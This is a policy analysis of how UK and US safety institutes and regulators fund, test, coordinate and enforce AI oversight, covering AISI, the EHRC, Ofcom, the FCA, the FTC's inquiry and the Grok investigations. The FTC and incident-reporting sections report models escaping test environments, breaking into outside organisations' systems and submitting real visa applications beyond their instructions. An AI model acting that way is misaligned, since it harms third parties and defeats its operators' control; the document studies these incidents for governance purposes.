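The amounts below show how differently ministers have funded safety institutes and existing regulators, though not all the money is for the same kind of work.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
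|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Testing and research on advanced AI |
| AISI | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Keeping up current operations |
| AISI | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026, years not given | More testing, research and technical standards |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | About $10 million a year | Reported in 2026 | Testing and voluntary standards |
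| EHRC | £17.1 million a year | 2012 to 2025/26 | All its work on equality and human rights |
| UK regulators together | £10 million | Announced February 2024 | Tools and skills for dealing with AI |
| UK regulators together | £3.6 million | 2025 | Mostly using AI to speed up regulators' own work |

AISI's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The spending plans in DSIT (2025) confirm that sum for 2025/26 but allow £60 million for each of the next four years, which is a 9% cut in cash terms and a larger one after inflation. In October 2026 HM Treasury reversed the cut. Its *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for AISI but gives no period. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, it would have £100 million a year.

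The American figure is less certain because it comes from the same Bloomberg column, not a published budget. If it is right, the American institute has less than a sixth of AISI's money, although most leading developers are in the United States.

The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, which Stephenson described as the minimum it then needed to perform its legal functions. The budget was still £17.1 million in early 2026, though she expected a small cost-of-living increase the following year. She said the freeze amounted to a 35% cut in real terms over ten years. Over the same period the EHRC took on more duties, including gender pay gap reporting.

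AISI needs more money than the EHRC because experiments on frontier models require expensive computers and people whom technology companies also want to hire, whereas the EHRC mainly needs lawyers and investigators. It matters more whether the EHRC can afford to do its own job, and ministers do not seem to have tried to find out. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future AI capacity before its 2025 spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

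The UK government's £10 million from 2024 was for the right purpose. It was meant to help regulators develop research and practical tools to monitor risks in their sectors, perhaps including new technical tools for examining AI systems (*UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*). The Commons technology committee calculated that an equal split among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish AI plans would give each about £714,000. The committee called the sum "clearly insufficient", according to the law firm Wiggin. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, reported that the committee compared each share to 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, which is not very informative because it doesn't show what the money could buy. At £100,000 a specialist, £714,000 would pay for seven people for one year, after which the regulator would have to find their salaries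 elsewhere.

The newer AI Capability Fund is smaller and has a different aim. It belongs to the Regulatory Innovation Office, which the government set up in October 2024 to remove regulatory obstacles to new technology. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) reported awarding £3.6 million in the fund's first year, and described the purpose as helping regulators adopt tools such as AI to speed up approvals and reduce the burden on firms. The projects fit that description:

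- Ofgem, the energy regulator, is developing an AI tool to speed up approvals for clean energy infrastructure, and the Civil Aviation Authority is using AI to analyse accident reports and hasten the adoption of drones, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*.
- The Office for Nuclear Regulation received £261,028 for a seven-month project on computer vision and data classification at nuclear sites (ONR (2025) describes it as supporting the safe use of AI there).
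- The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority work together, received £800,000 for a digital library of rules for innovators, as DRCF (2025) announced.

Only the nuclear project deals much with the risks of AI used by other organisations, and none of the four would help a regulator check whether a hiring tool or a credit model discriminates. This matters because Narayan relied on the fund in his evidence to Parliament. Lord Murray had asked him whether the courts, the ICO and the other routes to redress could cope with harm on the scale that AI makes possible. Narayan said he worried that offenders would automate faster than defenders, and mentioned the fund as a way of helping regulators keep up.

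The October 2026 Budget widened the gap. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the AI package at more than £700 million, with over £415 million for security. Neither that summary nor the Treasury's own list includes funding to help existing regulators detect discrimination or other everyday harms.

### Access to models and records

AISI's voluntary access to unreleased models is limited. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) explains that testers usually send prompts to the model through a programming interface and cannot inspect its training data. It also reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access AISI requested.

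Access improved after that, but events in 2026 showed that a developer's consent may not be enough to secure it. According to The Indian Express, newspapers reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. When testing resumed in October, Narayan was confident about the arrangement but admitted that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

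Regulators usually get involved later than safety institutes but have firmer rights. If the EHRC finds a possibly discriminatory outcome, it can examine the data behind the system, and the ICO can make a firm pay for a technical report. A request from the White House would not stop the FCA from obtaining a British lender's records. Foreign firms are harder to regulate, but Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service that ignores it. Breeze said in February that nobody had yet tested those powers.

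Neither kind of access gives a full view. AISI examines a model before any lender has adapted it and never sees the lender's applicants. The FCA can see the applicants, perhaps a year later, but may learn little about the underlying model, which may also have changed by then. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small alterations to a product can change its behaviour unpredictably and override its developers' safety features. A regulator using AISI's test of the original model could therefore be relying on results for what is in effect a different system.

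Ministers are considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to introduce rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. These rules could give public bodies information that they now have to find themselves. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the duty might cover only operators of essential services, the likely victims, and not AI companies.

### Capability tests and tests in context

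To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester at AISI can set up a computer with a known weakness, instruct the model to break in, and see whether it succeeds. The tester may try hundreds of times with different instructions to find out the most the model can do. One success in a hundred attempts may be alarming, since an attacker can also try a hundred times. The tester builds the target and knows what counts as success, so the test needs no real victim or customer data. The ability to break in comes largely from the model, so it carries over to any product built on that model unless safeguards stop it.

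A tester needs almost the reverse of this to find out whether a lender treats applicants fairly. The evidence is a pattern across many ordinary decisions, since no single refusal proves unfair treatment. That pattern depends partly on choices the lender made.

In an invented example, two lenders buy the same model, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. Each lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, with the same spread of scores. The lenders differ only in the lowest score they accept.

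| Lender | Lowest score accepted | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 750 of 1,000 | 720 of 1,000 | 0.96 |
| B | 70 | 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 |

Lender A has a small gap and Lender B a large one, although both use identical software. Someone testing the model before its release could not have predicted either gap without knowing who would apply and where each lender would set its limit.

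The gap does not show whether Lender B acts unfairly, because the model may be predicting repayment accurately. But women who score 65 may repay as reliably as men who score 72, in which case the model underrates women and Lender B is turning away good customers. Lender B's records can't reveal this, because it never lent to anyone who scored 65, but Lender A did. A financial regulator with powers over both lenders could combine their records, which neither lender could easily do alone and AISI could not do at all.

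Credit scoring can also cause harm without a frontier model. Many lenders use fairly simple statistical models, so no safety institute would ever have tested them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute reached similar conclusions after speaking to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation in companies, universities and civil society. It found current methods particularly poor at assessing effects on minority communities. Developers can also improve their results by training a model on the test questions or by choosing which tests to report. The researchers said that testers of drugs and aircraft engines, unlike those of AI, know fairly well how people will use the product. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, still thought the methods gave useful insights but said robust standards were lacking.

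The two kinds of test differ more in what they measure than in the tools they use. To check a lender's chatbot, a tester could submit thousands of pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. This is technically similar to how AISI sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts to try to get past its safeguards. AISI also gives away much of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, which regulators can use. But paired applications only show whether the system reacts to the name. If women score lower because the model penalises part-time earnings, both applications in any pair that lists part-time earnings would get the same low score, so the test would miss the problem.

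Some regulators have started testing AI in real settings. In its AI Live Testing scheme, the FCA works with firms as they try out AI in real market conditions. FCA (2026) announced a second group of firms and promised a report on good and poor practice later in the year. Live testing is much closer to what the lending example requires than anything a laboratory could do. But as with AISI's tests, firms apply to take part, so the lenders with the most to hide are unlikely to be tested.

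### The test of the police algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory tested police face-matching software for the Home Office and found false match rates of up to 9.9% for Black women. The laboratory is neither a safety institute nor a regulator.

A false match occurs when the software returns a picture of the wrong person. False match rates normally describe searches for people whose faces are not in the database. If that is the case here, about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would have returned someone else's picture. An officer is supposed to check the result, so a false match need not lead to an arrest, but it can bring an innocent woman into a police inquiry.

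The test sits somewhere between a capability test and a test in context. It required the algorithm the police actually used and photographs of people whose identity, sex and ethnicity the testers knew, but not knowledge of how any particular officer behaved. This is ordinary measurement work, for which Britain already had a laboratory. DSIT's plans gave the National Measurement System, the public programme that funds that laboratory and several others, £130 million for 2025/26, about twice AISI's budget. The British state could therefore still measure bias after AISI retreated from that work.

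The case also shows that a regulator without a laboratory depends on others to test systems and publish the results. The Home Office could arrange the test because it is responsible for the system, and it published the results even though they were embarrassing. A private company has much less reason to do either. Stephenson could use the police figures in her evidence, and she said the EHRC had strong powers to gather its own evidence. But the EHRC would need money to commission such tests and someone on staff who knew which ones to ask for.

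### What AISI has done for regulators

In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that a better understanding of advanced systems would inform the government's regulatory framework. By February 2025 the emphasis had moved. In its announcement of AISI's new name, republished by the defence and aerospace trade body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government said the institute's evidence would help policymakers keep the country safe. The government listed partners from wider government and the national security community, but named no regulator among them.

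The main evidence that AISI helps a regulator is still testimony from Narayan and Breeze that AISI often speaks to Ofcom and that Ofcom finds AISI's work on societal harms very helpful. Both were in a position to know, but both also had reasons to speak well of the arrangement. They described conversations and research, which amount to much less than a joint investigation or a test that AISI ran because Ofcom needed the result.

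AISI's published findings may matter as much as its conversations. Dame Chi Onwurah reminded Narayan that, according to AISI's December 2025 report, its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they examined. That finding gives Ofcom good reason to ask for proof when a company says its chatbot cannot give a child instructions for self-harm.

It is odd that the regulator ministers mention is Ofcom, which already had about 60 AI specialists. One explanation is that a body needs its own experts before it can make much use of AISI's. Another is that Narayan was responsible for both AISI and online safety at the time, which brought the two together. If the first is right, the EHRC will get little from AISI until it can hire. If the second is right, AISI's help to Ofcom may weaken, because AISI and online safety have belonged to different departments since July 2026. In October Narayan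 did announce that AISI would work with the culture department, which now has online safety, and with the National Cyber Security Centre on containing incidents caused by AI agents, but this is again security work.

Confidentiality limits what AISI can pass on. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the Bloomberg column. In 2024 the Commons technology committee wanted AISI to disclose which models it had tested before release, summarise the results and say whether it had asked for changes. A regulator could have used this information without a special arrangement with AISI, though developers might have become more reluctant to give AISI access.

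### Lending experts or hiring them

The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks AISI's expertise should serve regulators directly. It proposed in 2024 that AISI work with well-funded sectoral regulators to develop ways of testing AI products for particular uses, perhaps starting with tools the government was trying out. AISI would examine the people and procedures around a system as well as the software, and would also look at systems that are not at the frontier. Both AISI and the regulators would get legal powers to demand access and block unsafe releases.

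The main attraction is saving money, since the state has already recruited more than 100 scarce specialists. The UK has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), and giving each a team like Ofcom's would be expensive. If the 14 regulators that ministers wrote to in 2024 each employed 60 specialists at £100,000 a head, the 840 staff would cost £84 million a year, which is more than AISI's planned budget.

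Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute's findings support the other side's best argument. If tests of a model reveal little about the products built on it, then skill in testing models is only a modest advantage in testing products. The institute acknowledges that working with regulators is the change furthest from AISI's "existing comfort zone". An investigation of Lender B would need a statistician, someone who understands credit and a lawyer who knows the Equality Act, and experience of testing whether chatbots will explain how to make anthrax would add little.

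Technical work for a regulator also has to meet a different standard from work for AISI. AISI reports faults privately to the developer, but a firm may challenge a regulator's finding in court, where the expert has to explain the method and defend it under questioning. An expert bound by a non-disclosure agreement with the industry would be an awkward witness.

Regulators could employ their own specialists without copying Ofcom. Five in each of 14 regulators would be 70 people, costing about £7 million a year, or roughly a ninth of AISI's planned budget. Lending that many from AISI instead would take most of its technical staff. A team of five could decide which systems deserve attention, write the instructions for an outside test and notice when a firm's answer makes no sense, though it could not build a laboratory.

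The right position therefore depends a lot on the harm. For lending, hiring and benefit checks, regulators would gain more from their own staff and from measurement specialists such as the National Physical Laboratory than from AISI. But if a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a child, the behaviour may come largely from the underlying general-purpose model, and AISI's knowledge of how safeguards fail is relevant and hard to find elsewhere. This may be another reason Ofcom is the regulator AISI talks to.

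In 2024 the Commons technology committee suggested moving the cost of measurement onto firms. Gilbert + Tobin reports that the committee wanted developers and deployers to publish statistics on bias in their AI tools' outputs, much as employers report their gender pay gaps. Lender B would then have had to disclose the figures in the table above. Someone would still have to check the reports for misleading ones, and the EHRC took on pay gap reporting, among other duties, while its budget stayed flat. Five specialists would cost the EHRC about £500,000 a year, or 3% of that budget.

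## Duplication between institutes and regulators

If regulators hire their own AI specialists, developers may have to answer the same questions about the same model for several public bodies. This duplication uses up public money and engineers' time, and it is hardest on small firms with one lawyer.

One sign of duplication is that a firm could send the same answer to both a safety institute and a regulator, in which case one of them did not need to ask. More often, the two ask different questions but need some of the same documents to answer them. This overlap is useful because each may find something the other was not looking for, and sharing the documents would remove most of the extra work. Conflicting demands are worse than duplication or overlap, because the firm cannot meet one without failing the other.

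### One chatbot and four public bodies

Suppose a London company trains a general-purpose model and runs a public chatbot on it. Users can post their conversations for others to read, so the Online Safety Act applies. A bank also pays to use the model to answer customers' questions. The company deals with the ICO, Ofcom and AISI, and the bank deals with the FCA.

| Subject | ICO | Ofcom | FCA, through the bank | AISI |
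|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the company have a lawful reason to use people's data? | No | Rarely | No |
| Filters on what the chatbot produces | Do they stop it misusing personal data? | Do they stop illegal content and protect children? | Do they stop misleading answers to customers? | Can a tester get past them to obtain help with weapons or hacking? |
| Age checks | Do they collect more data than they need? | Do they keep children away from pornography? | No | No |
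| Complaints | Requests to see, correct or delete data | Reports of illegal content | Complaints to the bank | No |
| Main evidence | Data protection impact assessment | Risk assessments for illegal content and for children | The bank's file on its supplier and on customers' results | Access to the model, on which AISI runs its own tests |

All four bodies would need a description of the model, its filters and the company's own tests of them. If a trick for getting past the filters spread online, the company could send all four the same technical account of how it worked and when engineers fixed it. Their decisions would still differ. The ICO would consider whether the trick had exposed anyone's data, and Ofcom whether illegal content had reached users. The FCA would ask the bank whether customers had lost out, while AISI might try the same trick with questions about anthrax.

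William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that risk assessments under Ofcom's rules and data protection assessments would together give "a coherent picture". They might, but each regulator receives only the assessments made under its own rules unless someone combines the two.

Age checks come closest to duplication in this example. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that they were the key overlap between Ofcom's online safety work and the ICO's. But Ofcom wants the checks to work, while the ICO wants them to collect as little personal data as possible. A company that demanded a passport scan from every user might satisfy Ofcom and worry the ICO, so conflicting demands are a greater risk than repeated work.

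### The FTC's inquiry into frontier developers

In the example, each regulator stays near the point of use and leaves the dangerous capabilities of models to AISI. This has become less true. In 2026 the FTC began investigating what frontier models had done in their developers' own tests, which is about as far from the point of use as a consumer regulator can go.

OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then acknowledged that its model Claude had entered three organisations' systems without permission, after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). More such cases followed.

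The FTC made its inquiry public on 30 September. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it can issue before suing anyone. If a firm refuses to comply, the FTC would need a court to enforce the demand. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

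The request for marketing materials indicates that the FTC is relying on the ban on unfair or deceptive conduct, which it also used against Rite Aid and DoNotPay. If a company told customers that its safeguards were strong while its own records described agents breaking out of tests, the FTC could argue that the company had misled them. Unfairness may be harder to prove, because it requires substantial injury to consumers. The organisations that the models broke into were mostly not chatbot customers, and a government department that receives false forms is not a typical consumer.

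CAISI might examine the same models for their ability to hack, but it would have no reason to compare the results with an advertisement. The FTC's inquiry therefore doesn't repeat a safety institute's work, though both would need some of the same evidence, chiefly the records of what the agents did.

OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing documents that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. By early November the FTC had not announced any action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

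The inquiry also includes METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse their incidents. METR does work for private clients similar to what AISI does for the government, and it also relies on companies giving it access. If notes from such an analysis end up in an enforcement file, companies may share less with the next evaluator. This is a drawback of overlap, although the companies' lawyers would see the same disclosure as a drawback of any investigation.

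OpenAI does face something like true duplication, but from other enforcers. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued the company under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. An FTC case over OpenAI's marketing could depend on much the same question. The FTC's own inquiries had also overlapped. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the agency had been examining ChatGPT under consumer law since 2023 and had just opened a separate market study of chatbots, from which it could pass information to its investigators.

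### One incident, several reports

An incident at Anthropic is a good test of how much American requests overlap. While testing a model, the company told it to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

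Several public bodies now want to know about events like this. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, though its statement named no penalties (Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations, and its head, Jay Clayton, has made a reporting process a priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

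Days after that order, NIST, which houses CAISSI, published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, including ways for companies to share incident information with the three agencies. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the task force is interested in a broad range of events, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards). The three agencies concentrate on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so gets past its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause.

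The visa forms look like a control incident, and the task force used them as an example of why reporting should be compulsory. The FTC's demand for documents on incidents would presumably cover them too. All of these bodies need to know what the model did, when the company noticed, and which safeguard failed. A company could put those facts in a single record, but at present it has to work out separately what each body wants.

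The official accounts may also conflict. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. The three agencies drew up their guidance for cases where an agent does something nobody told it to do. Both descriptions may be right about different incidents, or about different parts of one. The forms resulted both from an instruction to fill in a form and from the model's decision to use the real website. A second investigation is justified here because a single agency's reading could otherwise settle the matter.

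Hoefer also describes a drawback of a shared record. A candid report of what a company's engineers knew, and when, helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next failure. Companies will write more guarded reports for NIST if they expect the FTC to read them. The duplication might therefore be partly justified, because separate channels let a company speak more freely to the technical agencies.

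The European Commission has asked both companies about the same incidents again. It asked how many had occurred, whether any had hit European firms, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek. It sent each company two requests for information and had their replies by 24 November. Bloomberg expected a formal investigation to open in December or January. Only the question about European firms is unique to the Commission. But its legal basis is different, because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of development itself. The Commission can therefore ask whether a company tested safely without having to show that the company deceived a customer.

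### Banks and the frontier

British financial regulators have started working on cyberattacks, AISI's strongest subject. On 2 September 2026 the FCA published a review of how financial firms were using, testing and preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities. The same day, the Bank of England published a companion article on the "harness", the tools, data and controls around a model when an organisation uses it. Neither publication set new rules, according to Mondaq.

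AISI tests whether a model can break into a computer, while the firms in the FCA's review described what happens to a bank once models can find weaknesses much faster than people can repair them. Suppose a model reports 500 possible weaknesses in a bank's software every week, and experts dismiss four-fifths of them as false alarms. If engineers can fix only 40 of the remaining 100, the backlog grows by 60 a week. Models can also combine several minor flaws to break into a system, so a bank that repairs only the flaws with the highest severity ratings may remain vulnerable.

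A bank's backlog depends on how many engineers it has and how quickly it can change its systems. The firms also said that a model's usefulness to them depended more on the harness than on the model. The FCA may therefore learn little about a particular bank from AISI's score for a model.

The FCA or the Bank would duplicate AISI's work if it built a laboratory to measure how well each new model can hack, since the results are the same whoever buys the model. The September publications instead collected firms' experience. The FCA and the Bank could easily have duplicated each other's work, since both supervise large banks, but they split the subject and published together.

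### Two inquiries into Grok

Britain's best example of two regulators examining one AI product is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Grok has an account on Musk's social network, X, and a separate app. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January. It looked at how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and what moderators did with the reports. In February, the ICO opened formal investigations into both the company that runs X and xAI. It set out to establish whether the companies had used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had designed and deployed Grok with safeguards against this kind of misuse.

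These are different questions about the same images. A platform could remove every illegal image within an hour and still have broken data protection law by letting the chatbot make them. But the regulators' interests did overlap on privacy. Breeze told the Joint Committee that one ground of Ofcom's investigation was whether X had taken people's privacy rights properly into account, which X would also have to explain to the ICO.

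The ICO could also investigate a part of the problem that Ofcom could not. Ofcom said at the outset that gaps in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Data protection law is not limited to listed types of service, so the ICO could ask about the app's design and xAI's role as the developer. Without the ICO's inquiry, which might have looked like a duplicate of Ofcom's, no regulator would have been formally investigating the company that built the model.

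By 14 October, when Ofcom published *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, its inquiry had led to changes, but the regulator had not decided whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had used its formal powers to discover that people could view pornography through some X accounts without proving their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the inquiry to concentrate on illegal content and complaints. Before ruling that X broke the law, Ofcom must issue a provisional view and let X respond. The ICO said in February that it would not comment while its investigation continued, and it does not seem to have published a decision.

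Some of the most useful changes were to xAI's separate app, which Ofcom had no power over. After talking to Ofcom, xAI blocked the app from making images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped UK users from making or viewing pornographic images there, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom was in much the same position as AISI here, because it could ask for changes but not require them. However, it had an open investigation into a sister company, which probably made its requests more persuasive than a laboratory's would have been.

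### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The ICO and Ofcom started coordinating early. They share an office building and, with the Competition and Markets Authority, set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020. The FCA joined in 2021. The forum is voluntary and has no legal powers, and its members keep their own powers.

The DRCF reduces duplication mainly by getting its members to compare their rules before firms have to deal with them. According to Bird & Bird, its 2025/26 plan included working out how each member's rules applied to AI and resolving conflicts between them. In October 2025 it asked businesses what problems they had using AI agents, so that a firm could send its views to four regulators at once. From April 2024 it also ran a year-long pilot advice service that gave innovators a single reply to questions involving more than one member's rules.

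Firms seem to want regulators to coordinate. Malcolm told the Joint Committee that industry sometimes criticised sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, because each regulator dealt only with its own area. The ICO and the FCA are now jointly preparing a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. A lender that follows the code should not have to reconcile separate advice from each regulator about the same credit model.

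The EHRC is not a member of the DRCF. Breeze said the forum had done a one-off project with it on fairness in AI, and described Ofcom's relationships with the two other regulators at the hearing as having "different intensities". In the chatbot example, the four members could agree on how the bank should explain its decisions without the EHRC taking part. The EHRC could still investigate the bank, so its absence makes conflicting advice more likely.

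AISI is not a member of the forum either. That makes sense for a forum of regulators, since AISI gives no orders that could clash with theirs. But the members have no regular place to learn which tests AISI has already run, which would matter more if the FCA started to commission tests of frontier models. The Bank of England is also not a member, although the September publications suggest that it and the FCA can coordinate without the forum.

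### Institutes and standards bodies

The older complaint about duplication concerned standards bodies. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studied the first safety institutes in the UK, the United States and Japan. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, its report recorded criticism that the institutes overlapped with existing institutions such as standards bodies, and that they specialised too much. Both complaints can be true, because a narrow body can still pick a subject that another body already covers.

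Standards bodies were working on AI before the safety institutes existed. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI, with policies, risk assessments and regular reviews. An institute that wrote its own management rules for companies would repeat that work.

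The reply to the criticism is that the institutes mostly develop ways to measure what models can do, which are needed before anyone can write a good standard. A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 perfectly without learning whether its model would help a chemist make a nerve agent, because there was no agreed method for measuring that when the standard appeared. CAISSI's chemistry test, developed with Scale AI, is an attempt at such a method. Standards bodies also need consensus among their members, which can take years, while developers release new models every few months.

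The reply works less well when institutes work on standards themselves. AISI now has extra money for this work, and CAISI already helps industry do it. This is less of a problem in the United States because CAISI is part of NIST, whose director can stop it and the standards staff from repeating each other's work. AISI has no such link to the British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body.

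### Whether the remit matters

AISI's narrow remit did not prevent the overlaps of 2026. By then it had officially concentrated on security for more than a year, but the FCA and the Bank of England still took up frontier cyber risk because banks were exposed to it. In the United States, the FTC began working in an area covered by an institute with an even narrower remit. Regulators respond to harms to the people they protect, and the most advanced models now cause some of those harms.

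When an institute's remit is narrow, a regulator can be left to do the upstream work itself. The ICO had planned to seek assurances from developers about the personal data in their training sets, and by October 2026 ten leading developers had changed or promised to change their practices after it intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. AISI could not have done this for the ICO, since it cannot say what the law requires. But if AISI had kept privacy among its subjects, where its 2023 founding paper had put it, it might have measured how often each model repeats personal details from its training data, which would have given the ICO evidence for its talks with the developers. This would have been duplication only if the ICO had paid for the same measurement.

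A broad remit carries some risk of duplication because it gives an institute more subjects in common with regulators. AISI already studies emotional attachment to chatbots, which also concerns Ofcom, and both could survey the same users. But AISI can't demand documents, so a developer that has already answered Ofcom can decline to answer AISI. This limits the burden on firms more effectively than any list of permitted topics.

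In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced the most duplication, as enforcers, security agencies and a White House task force asked them about the same incidents. The remits of AISI and CAISI did not cause this, and changing them would not have reduced the FTC's demands. If Parliament gave AISI the legal right of access that the Commons business committee wants, AISI could require companies to supply test records that the ICO and Ofcom also use. Its remit could then affect how much duplication those companies face.

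## Regulators that have powers and do not use them

An enforcement gap is a harm that a regulator could pursue but does not, by choice or because the government has told it to stop. New laws and extra specialists do not close the gap.

Regulators have to choose between cases, so one dropped complaint proves little. A regulator with 100 good complaints and enough staff for ten will drop 90 for lack of capacity. A better sign of an enforcement gap is that a regulator stops taking a whole class of cases while the law stays the same. A regulator that has never brought a certain kind of case is harder to judge, because it may have found no breach, failed to prove one, or preferred not to look. For this reason, enforcement in British finance is hard to judge, while enforcement of American discrimination law since 2025 is much easier to assess.

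### "Wait and see" in British finance

Britain's financial regulators can't easily blame a lack of money. The FCA charges the firms it regulates more than £750 million a year in fees, over 40 times the EHRC's budget. The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority, and its Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole.

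In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. About 75% of British financial firms were already using AI. The committee worried about credit and insurance decisions that customers cannot understand, products tailored in ways that shut out disadvantaged people, and fraud.

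The 75% figure shows how common AI is but is weak evidence of harm, since it includes any bank that uses AI only to summarise meetings. The committee's argument about preparation was better, because the senior manager who has to answer for an AI system under the FCA's rules needs to know what reasonable care looks like when nobody can fully explain the model. The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026, and it also wanted stress tests designed for AI. It wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the same deadline, which would let financial regulators oversee these non-financial suppliers, whose failure could threaten the financial system.

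The replies appeared in April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label and said that existing rules already applied to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the most detailed defence. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she listed a 2022 discussion paper on how the rules applied to AI, 2023 principles for managing model risk, and several rounds of meetings with firms. She also said financial firms did not yet seem to be using generative AI or AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system, though she expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

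| What the committee wanted | The reply in April 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests designed for AI | The Bank agreed that such tests were valuable and was studying scenarios | The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in a 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience |
| FCA guidance by the end of 2026 | The FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how its rules apply to AI | The FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in October, with no new rules |
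| Major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026 | The Treasury was gathering evidence and expected its first decisions that year | The Treasury had designated nine suppliers, including four large cloud providers |

The FCA and the Treasury had said much the same in their April replies to the committee, which the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises. By December the regulators had answered each demand at least in part. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other suppliers in November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might also need to designate specific AI firms (Mondaq, 2026, *UK Designates First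 Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*). Designating a cloud company gives regulators no power over a separate developer that sells its model directly to banks.

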